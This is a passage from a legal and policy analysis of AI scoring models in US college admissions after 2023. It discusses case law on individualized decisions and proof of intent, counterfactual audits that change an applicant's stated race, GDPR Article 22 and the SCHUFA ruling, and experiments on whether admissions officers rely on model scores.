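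A consistent human reader is in a similar position. If she would reach the same decision about the same file on different days, her decisions also follow a general policy, even if she could never write it down. Anyone who thinks a fixed function cannot treat people as individuals must either say the same about her or accept that being inconsistent is a way of giving people individual attention.

The philosopher Frederick Schauer, discussed in the textbook chapter, argues that judgments about individuals depend on generalizations. In the chapter's example, an insurer charges the owner of a bright red sports car more because such cars have more accidents. The owner, an excellent driver, objects to being grouped with the others. The insurer could record his driving with a device, but the recording would be informative only when compared with other drivers' recordings, so the insurer would still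 be generalizing, though from more relevant facts.

Schauer and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen accept that a decision-maker may ignore relevant facts that are too burdensome to collect. But the chapter argues that people can often provide such facts with little effort if the system lets them. By this standard, a model that uses an applicant's entire essay could treat her more individually than a tired reader who skims it.

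The legal philosopher Benjamin Eidelson has a more demanding account, in which treating someone as an individual requires giving reasonable weight to evidence of how she has shaped her life through her choices. On this view, the applicant's campaign for a complaints procedure matters in a way that her zip code does not, even if both predict success equally well. Chief Justice Roberts drew a similar line when he allowed credit for courage and determination but not for race. A model could meet this standard in its results if the credit it gave depended on what applicants had done. An auditor could test this with matched essays.

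The comparison with a consistent reader leaves out that people can change how they read. After an unusual file, a person may realize that her usual approach is wrong, discuss it with colleagues, and read the next file differently. A model can respond to an unusual file, but its function stays the same until someone changes it. A human reader can also give reasons that others can challenge. The chapter cites Katherine Strandburg's argument that institutions demand reasons from people precisely because people are inscrutable and prone to error.

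Applying a rule consistently does not justify it. A coach who always chooses runners by the color of their sneakers is consistent but still arbitrary. Being fixed does not by itself disqualify a function, but the college must be able to defend what the function rewards.

### Death sentences and disability benefits

The Supreme Court has also considered when a rule may replace judgment in areas other than admissions. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), it struck down, by five votes to four, a law that made death the automatic sentence for first-degree murder. North Carolina had adopted the law after the Court objected in 1972 to the arbitrary results of giving juries free choice. James Woodson had waited in a car as a lookout during a robbery in which a store cashier was killed, and he received the same sentence as a man who had gone inside. According to the lead opinion, the law treated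 people as "a faceless, undifferentiated mass", and the sentencer had to consider each offender's character, record and crime.

By contrast, the Court upheld the use of a fixed grid in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983). Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid with a back condition and high blood pressure, had applied for federal disability benefits, and the government had to decide whether she could do other work in the national economy. It used to ask a vocational expert in each case, but in 1978 it adopted a grid that combined physical ability, age, education and work experience. Once a judge had made findings on these four points, the grid determined whether such work existed. The statute required individual decisions, but the Court reasoned that the number of suitable jobs in the country does not depend on who is applying. A judge still had to assess each claimant's own abilities at a hearing, where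 claimants could also argue that the grid did not fit them.

An admissions decision involves both general questions and questions about the individual applicant. *Heckler* suggests that a formula could settle a general question, such as how well high school grades predict grades at a particular college. But how an applicant responded to racial slurs is a fact about her, and a language model that assessed her response would be making the kind of judgment that the disability system left to a judge. Most applicants also have no hearing at which to correct the model's assessment.

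Neither case controls admissions. In *Woodson* the Court interpreted the ban on cruel and unusual punishments, and in 1991 it refused to extend that rule to a mandatory life sentence for an adult drug offender. In *Heckler* it interpreted the Social Security Act and welcomed the grid's efficiency and uniformity, but in *Gratz* it rejected administrative difficulty as an excuse for Michigan's index. The grid did not classify anyone by race, so the government did not have to satisfy strict scrutiny. A college whose model uses race therefore cannot rely on *Heckler*, although a college whose model truly ignores race is closer to that case.

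### What changed in 2023

Before 2023, admissions programs could use race only if they gave applicants individualized consideration. Such consideration no longer makes it lawful to give weight to race itself, even if the weight varies with the facts of each applicant's life.

A college that gives race no weight does not have to review applicants holistically and may admit them by test scores alone. Whether a model counts as individualized consideration therefore matters much less than it did in 2010, and a court would mainly ask whether race affected the result.

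Individual assessment still matters for essays about race, where a model would have to respond to what the applicant did, not just to the topic.

A written number could also help in a narrow exception. Ho and Xiang looked to cases about government contracts, in which courts have sometimes let public bodies favor minority-owned firms to remedy the bodies' own past discrimination. The public body needs a "strong basis in evidence" and must match the remedy to the harm, so it has to measure both. In their example, if Michigan found that its preference for alumni's children had disadvantaged minority applicants by an average of 20 points, it could offer that finding as grounds for a 20-point correction.

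The 2020 example looks weak now. The 2023 ruling left room to remedy specific, identified violations of the law, but a preference for alumni's children is not necessarily one. A college that could prove such a violation would still have a better case with a measured adjustment than with an unquantified "plus".

### Are statistics enough?

Salib and Krishnamurthi predicted in 2023 that colleges could keep using race much as before if they stopped acknowledging it. Their argument relies on earlier rulings that had made it hard for black plaintiffs to prove discrimination.

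In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), two black applicants to the Washington, D.C. police force challenged a verbal test that black applicants failed about four times as often as white ones. The Supreme Court held that unequal results do not violate the Constitution without a discriminatory purpose. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer challenged his sentence using a statistical study. It found that, after adjusting for other factors, defendants were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence if the victim was white rather than black. The Court held that the study did not show that anyone in McCleskey's own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose.

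Private lawsuits under Title VI also require intentional discrimination. Under *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), judges can dismiss a complaint before the plaintiff can demand internal documents if the disparity it describes has an obvious innocent explanation. Colleges that use holistic review consider so many factors that they can nearly always offer one. Salib and Krishnamurthi found only three other lawsuits based on the limits in *Gratz*, and none of those plaintiffs had won on the merits.

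Their argument shows why a difference in admission rates alone will seldom win a case, but they go too far in claiming that only direct proof of intent is enough. *Davis* allowed judges to infer purpose from all the facts, including unequal results. In 1977 the Court added that judges should examine circumstantial evidence, such as the events leading up to a decision and departures from normal procedure. In August 2026 a judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit that accuses the University of Washington of bias against Asian Americans, according to WFMD's *Star student rejected by 16 colleges, hired by Google, gets legal win* (2026). So a college cannot count on getting such complaints dismissed at the start.

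The Supreme Court may soon change the standard for proving that a race-neutral policy intentionally discriminates. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) reports that the justices took up a case about four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. The lower courts had dismissed it because Asian American students were still winning places at a higher rate than applicants overall. The justices will decide whether challengers must show that such a policy disproportionately harms their group.

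The answer could matter greatly for models because officials could train 50 versions without race, compare the racial mix each would admit, and keep the one they liked best. If every group's share of admissions at least matched its share of applicants, a court applying the lower courts' test might end the case before anyone asked why officials chose that version. The parents' lawyers make the same complaint about school officials who set racial targets and meet them with a neutral rule. If the parents win, the records comparing the 50 versions could become the main evidence.

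### Rerunning the decision

*McCleskey* distinguishes a pattern across many decisions from the cause of one decision. Nobody could ask the same jury to sentence McCleskey again as if the officer he killed had been black, but an auditor can rerun a model on the same applicant with only her stated race changed. Suppose she was rejected with a score of 98 when the cutoff was 100, and the change raises her score to 102. The auditor then has evidence about her own case, which the Georgia study could not provide about McCleskey's.

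*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) argues that proving discrimination will be easier when algorithms are involved, "or at least it should be", but only if the law regulates how people design the algorithms. Xiang and Raji likewise consider bias easier to measure in an algorithm than in people, at least in theory.

The test can also help a college show that race did not change a decision. If the same change raises another applicant's score from 70 to 74, race had a weight in his case, but he would have been rejected anyway. In *Texas v. Lesage* (1999), the Supreme Court held that an applicant in that position could not recover damages from a public university, though he could still ask a court to stop an ongoing practice. A college with a model can rerun the file to show that the decision would have been the same, which a committee can only assert.

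A rerun is informative only if the altered file is realistic, and changing a race entry can make the essay implausible. Several realistic versions that all raise the score above 100 would be much more persuasive than one. Even then, the auditor would have shown only that race caused the rejection, and the Constitution and Title VI also require intent.

### Whose intent counts?

Xiang and Raji point out that intent is a human characteristic, so an algorithm can't have it. The court would have to look for intent in the people involved. The reviewers whose decisions trained the model may have intended to favor some applicants in 2019, but doing so was lawful, and they had no intentions about people applying in 2026.

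Employment law offers a partial comparison. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), supervisors hostile to an employee's military service made reports that led an apparently unbiased manager to fire him. The Supreme Court held that the hospital could be liable if the supervisors acted out of that hostility and meant to get him fired. Past reviewers resemble the supervisors in that their judgments influence a later decision, but they weren't trying to influence it.

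That leaves the officials who chose the training data and deployed the model. Their intent would depend partly on what they knew, and the kind of racial effect would also matter. Courts have not ruled on these situations, so the table gives likely answers.

| What an audit finds | If the college did not know | If the college keeps the model anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Scores depend on a race entry | The college used race openly and needs no hostile motive to be liable | The same, with no excuse of ignorance |
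| There is no race entry, but stating the applicant's race in an essay changes the score | Unsettled, because race caused the result but perhaps nobody meant it to | Strong evidence that the college accepts a racial weight |
| Scores depend only on a proxy | Probably lawful, unless officials chose the proxy for its racial effect | Depends on whether the college has a nonracial reason for the points |

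The last row is difficult because a school can know about a racial effect without wanting it. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that favored veterans for state jobs, although more than 98% of the state's veterans were men. The state knew the law would hurt women but had adopted it to reward military service.

A college may not have such a reason. Consider System C, the invented model that gave 12.3 points for membership in a club because the club indicated race. If an audit traced all of those points to the old racial preference, the college could not say that it valued the club, and keeping the points would look like a decision to keep the preference. If the college did value the commitment that membership shows, its position would be more like that of Massachusetts.

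Courts can also hold a school liable for damages under Title IX, which bans sex discrimination in education, if its officials know about sexual harassment and are deliberately indifferent to it. A plaintiff could argue by analogy that a college is deliberately indifferent if it learns that its model penalizes Asian American names and keeps using the model. The analogy is reasonable, since the college can fix or withdraw its model more easily than it can control students' behavior.

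The Justice Department already looks for the purpose behind neutral-looking criteria. Fortune's *DOJ accuses Duke law school of favoring Black applicants* (2026) quotes Harmeet Dhillon, then head of the department's civil rights division, as saying that using "diversity" essay questions to identify applicants of preferred races is still illegal. On that theory, a college that added an essay question to help a model recover race would be liable because of that purpose.

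If knowing about a problem creates liability, a college may prefer not to audit its model. Ho and Xiang call turning a blind eye the worst response to legal risk. A judge could discourage it by treating a college's refusal to run a cheap, standard test as evidence against the college, and a prompt correction as evidence in its favor.

### Getting access to the model

A plaintiff cannot test the model without some way to run it, and the college may have bought it from a company that considers it a trade secret. An auditor can change a file and compare scores without seeing the code or parameters, so the company could keep the model on its own computers while a court-appointed expert submitted the files. Judges can also order disclosure under rules that stop the other side from using or publishing trade secrets.

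The college would need to have kept the exact version of the model that made the decisions, along with its prompt and settings, because rerunning an updated version would test a different model. To investigate whether the model used a proxy for race, an auditor would also need the training files and reliable records of applicants' race. These raise privacy problems that a confidentiality agreement with the company does not solve.

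The government's dispute with Harvard shows that even a powerful plaintiff may have trouble getting files. Rahman (2026) explains in *Trump suffers another legal setback in escalating Harvard battle* that the judge dismissed the case because the Justice Department had skipped required steps before suing. The judge expressly did not decide whether agencies may demand data on individual applicants.

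Other colleges have been more forthcoming. In November 2026 Dhillon, who had announced her resignation, said that she had opened more than 100 investigations into universities and that dozens were sending data every quarter. The Harvard Crimson's *Former DOJ Civil Rights Chief Says Division Exploring AI Use* (2026) reports that the division was exploring using AI to analyze the data, a task it had traditionally given to statisticians. A model trained on a college's decisions could suggest where race mattered, but it would only approximate the admissions committee and would make errors of its own. Changing an applicant's race in that model would show how the model's output changes, which may not match what the committee would have done. If the college itself uses a model to make decisions, investigators can run the same test on the model that made them.

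### Competing algorithms

Some legal scholars have proposed letting the parties submit rival models. The institution would withhold part of its data, each side would build a model from the rest, and the model that best predicted the withheld data would win.

Locking some of the records prevents applicants from tailoring a model to all the known results. An applicant who could see every record might notice that several successful students had worked at a car wash, as she had, and build a model that rewarded it. Her model would fit those records, but car-wash experience would probably not improve its predictions on new ones. If it did improve predictions on the locked records, she would have found something the college had missed.

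The proposal suits a question with an agreed answer, such as which students will earn good grades. Its supporters acknowledge that a university may be unable or unwilling to state all of its goals. They suggest that the university might use the winning academic model to fill perhaps 60% of its places and have people fill the rest.

Comparing models on accuracy could do harm in a discrimination case. If the locked data are decisions from 2019, a model that uses race could score highest because it reproduces a preference that is now illegal.

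The contest would be more useful if its rules also required measuring how much weight each model gives to race. Suppose the college's model and a plaintiff's model predict first-year grades equally well on 2,000 locked files, but changing an applicant's stated race moves the college's scores by four points on average and never moves the plaintiff's. The college could then no longer argue that it needed its own model to predict grades.

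Xiang and Raji describe a similar step in disparate-impact cases, where a plaintiff can win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative serves the same legitimate goals. Plaintiffs can no longer use that test under the main Title VI rules, but a rival model could still serve as circumstantial evidence of intent to discriminate, especially if the college knew about it and kept using its own.

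## Does a human with the final say change the answer?

A college sued over its model could reply that admissions officers make every final decision. Institutions usually describe their models as aids to human decision-makers. In 2010 this reply might have satisfied the procedural reading of *Grutter*, as long as people actually read each file. It would have been weaker if they read only some, because a committee that reviewed selected files did not save Michigan's points system. Since 2023 the main issue has been whether a racial weight in the score still changes who gets in, which depends on how officers use the score.

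### Three ways to use a score

A college can use scores to decide which files officers read first. If officers then read every file with equal care, the order should matter little. It matters more if a low score means only a quick check, as it did with GRADE in Texas. Suppose 200 applicants each have a 20% chance of admission after a full reading but only 5% after a quick check. If a hidden penalty moved all 200 into the quick-check pile, they would receive about 30 fewer offers of admission.

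A college can instead show admissions officers the model's score beside the file. A hidden weight then affects the outcome only if the score influences the officer, who might read a borderline essay more generously next to a 9 than next to a 6.

The score can also replace one of several readers. Virginia Tech has used an AI model this way for essays since the 2025–26 admissions cycle. Each applicant writes four short essays. Two people used to score each essay, and now one person and the model do, according to Fortune (2025). The university trained the model on past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric. At the fall 2025 volume of 57,622 first-year applications (Virginia Tech, *FAQs*, 2025), the model would take over about 230,000 readings a year.

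Virginia Tech used to have a third person read an essay if the first two readers' scores differed by more than four points on a 12-point scale. Its new process lowers that threshold to two points and leaves admissions decisions entirely to people (Virginia Tech, 2025). Juan Espinoza, who oversees enrollment there, told Fortune that the model only confirms the human readers' scores. He also said several colleges were interested but waiting to see how people reacted. Virginia Tech does not appear to have published a comparison of the model's scores across racial groups.

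A model that only confirms scores can still change them, because it affects which essays get another reader. Suppose an essay deserves an 8, but human readers are equally likely to give it 5, 8 or 11. If the human's and the model's scores differ by more than two points, another person reads the essay and gives the correct score. Otherwise the human score stands. Now suppose the model applies a hidden two-point penalty to this applicant's group.

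| Human reader's score | Final score if the model gives 8 | Final score if the model gives 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8, after another reading | 5, because the gap is only 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 8, because the gap is only 2 |
| 11 | 8, after another reading | 8, after another reading |
| Average | 8 | 7 |

The applicant loses a point on average, although the model's score never enters the total. The biased model's score agrees with the harsh reader's, so nobody checks the harsh score. If the college averaged the human and AI scores, the model's penalty would also lower the total directly. An auditor could look for unchecked harsh scores by having people reread a random sample of the essays on which the reader's and model's scores agreed.

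### When does a score become the decision?

Courts have considered this question in criminal sentencing and consumer credit. Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The sentencing judge mentioned his high score on COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, and sent him to prison for six years. Loomis argued that he had a right to an individualized sentence and that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because the company kept its method secret.

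In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It allowed judges to consider a risk score as one factor among several, but not to let the score determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges must have other reasons that support the sentence. The score must also come with written warnings, including that the tool's maker does not disclose how the tool weighs the factors and that some studies had questioned whether it rates minority offenders as too risky.

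Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that a judge may consider the score but not rely on it. That distinction is hard to enforce. The sentencing judge had said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the higher court gave weight to that statement. Like the Harvard officers' testimony, the judge's statement is better evidence of intent than of the score's effect. *Loomis* would also do little to help a college whose score contains a racial weight, because since 2023 colleges may not consider race even as one factor among several.

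European law has a stricter test. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and is based solely on automated processing. The EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It said its customers made the actual decisions.

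The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. The judges also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, there would be a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank generally could not. An applicant to a college that bought its scores from a vendor could face the same gap.

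Under the ruling, such a score is unlawful unless the person explicitly consents, it is necessary for a contract, or a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it. Even then, the law tightly restricts the use of data that reveal racial origin.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depended on a factual finding about how banks behave. The same admissions score could therefore count as a decision at a college that nearly always follows it and as only an aid at one that often departs from it. But close agreement between scores and outcomes doesn't prove that anyone relied on the scores, because a bank that ignored the score and looked at the same unpaid debts would refuse many of the same people.

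The EU may soon revise Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the package would no longer treat Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of that change from a compromise text discussed by the member states. A later draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restates the individual's right but adds that an organization may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. This broadens an exception but does not change the SCHUFA test for what counts as a decision.

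The member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks on the final text can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to have one in February. For now, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling apply.

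### An experiment in a real admissions cycle

Researchers can test whether people rely on a score by changing the score and leaving the applicant the same. Hansol Lee, AJ Alvero, René Kizilcec and Thorsten Joachims did this at a highly selective American university in 2022 and reported the results in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* The experiment covered 19,545 regular-decision applications, of which the university accepted 5.44%. The university had made test scores optional and wanted another signal to help admissions officers allocate their attention.

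The researchers trained two models to predict admission from the same kinds of information, including race, sex and alumni ties but not recommendation letters or the main test scores. Model 1 learned from the 2020–21 decisions, and Model 2 learned from those and the previous year's. On a separate group of early-decision applicants, Model 1 ranked an admitted applicant above a rejected one 81% of the time, and Model 2 did so 82% of the time.

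Officers saw a score from 1 to 10, with each number covering about a tenth of the applicants. The models disagreed on 73.2% of applicants, much as the retrained models in the earlier study had disagreed about who belonged in the top pool. For each applicant, officers saw the score from one randomly chosen model and did not know which model it was. Deliberately showing them a worse score for some applicants would have been unethical, but this design let the researchers compare higher and lower scores without using a model they knew to be inferior.

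They then calculated, for applicants on whom the models disagreed,

effect = admission rate with the higher score shown − admission rate with the lower score shown

| | Applicants | Higher score shown | Lower score shown | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 gave the higher score | 7,166 | 4.5% | 4.2% | 0.3 points |
| Model 2 gave the higher score | 7,139 | 4.3% | 3.7% | 0.6 points |
| All disagreements | 14,305 | 4.4% | 4.0% | 0.4 points |

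The margin of error for the combined effect runs from −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, so the data are consistent with no effect. Bigger disagreements did not consistently have bigger effects. Among applicants who got a 9 or 10 from at least one model, the average effect was slightly negative.

Admission rates nevertheless rose steadily with the displayed score. Officers and models mostly favored the same applicants, but the specific score shown made little difference to the officers' decisions. A court that looked only at how often decisions followed the scores could have mistaken this agreement for reliance.

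The researchers conclude that the result rules out effects larger than about one percentage point. An effect of one point is small in absolute terms, but it would raise a 4% chance of admission by about a quarter. The evidence is also weaker for URM applicants, who matter most here. Their estimated effect was 1.6 points, with a margin of error from about −0.9 to 4.0.

### A weight that both models share

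Officers in the experiment always saw a score, from either Model 1 or Model 2. Both models may contain the same hidden weight, which limits what the experiment can reveal about it. URM applicants averaged 7.4 from Model 1 and 7.9 from Model 2, while other applicants averaged 5.2 and 5.1. Part of the gap between the groups may reflect a preference for URM applicants, which was still lawful in 2022, and part may reflect other attributes.

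Suppose race raised an applicant's two scores, one from 5 to 7 and the other from 6 to 8. The officers would see either the 7 or the 8, and comparing those two cases would reveal nothing about the two points that race added to both.

When the models disagreed, their scores differed by about two points on average. If officers respond to a shared weight as they did to these disagreements, a hidden two-point penalty on 1,000 such applicants would result in roughly four fewer offers of admission, or as many as eleven within the margin of error.

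The estimate could be too low. Officers may have paid little attention to the scores, or they may have used them but ignored small differences. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. If officers do use the scores, a large weight that both models share could matter more than the disagreements did.

The university also didn't let any score automatically advance or eliminate an applicant, though officers could use scores to choose which files to read first or to flag one they might have overlooked. The result therefore doesn't apply to a college that reads only the highest-scoring half of its files.

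A college could test how a score affects its officers' decisions by showing it for some randomly chosen applicants and hiding it for others. In a similar trial with judges, cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Kosuke Imai and colleagues found that providing a pretrial risk assessment had little overall effect on decisions. But Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that in Virginia felony sentencing, higher risk scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, though judges still made exceptions, notably for young defendants with high scores. A college therefore can't assume from the admissions experiment that its officers would resist a score.

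### When people overrule the score

Officers who resist a score do not necessarily make fairer decisions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare hotline workers use an algorithm's risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for black and white children, but the workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that child-welfare workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

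Alex Albright studied a Kentucky bail reform that used risk scores to set a recommended default for each defendant. Judges overrode the default in favor of harsher conditions more often for black defendants than for comparable white ones, which widened the racial gap in pretrial detention.

People had the final say in both places, so that alone cannot explain why the gap narrowed in one and widened in the other. A person who overrides a score replaces the model's weights with their own, which may be better or worse. A smaller gap does not prove better judgment, since the groups' circumstances may differ. But the Kentucky comparison is troubling because the defendants were similar.

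American admissions law also limits how an officer may correct a model. An officer who suspects that the model underrates black applicants may not raise all their ratings to compensate, because she would then be giving race a weight herself. She may credit persistence that the model missed in a particular essay, but the college has to correct the general fault in the model itself.

### How a hidden weight gets past the reader

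A hidden weight is most likely to affect admissions when the score decides whether anyone reads the file properly, even if the school calls the score an aid. St George's medical school used a program to screen applicants before interviews, so interviewers could not correct a penalty against someone the program had already excluded.

When a model replaces one reader, the effect depends on how the college combines the two scores and which disagreements bring in another person. A small penalty is the hardest to catch because it rarely makes the scores differ enough to trigger that review. The weight affects decisions least directly when officers read the whole file and see the score beside it. The 2022 experiment suggests that the weight may then have little effect on experienced officers' decisions, but does not show that it has none.

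The design can also change without anyone announcing it. If applications rise by 10% a year and the staff doesn't grow, officers may start skimming files with low scores, so that a score meant only to inform them becomes a cutoff in practice. A college could detect this by recording how long officers spend on files at each score.

An unbiased officer does not necessarily protect the college from liability, just as an apparently unbiased manager did not automatically protect the hospital in *Staub*. A college that knew its model gave weight to race and kept showing officers the scores would have trouble relying on the officers' independence.

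The college would have better evidence of that independence if officers recorded their own ratings before seeing the score. It could count how often they changed a rating afterward, and for which applicants.
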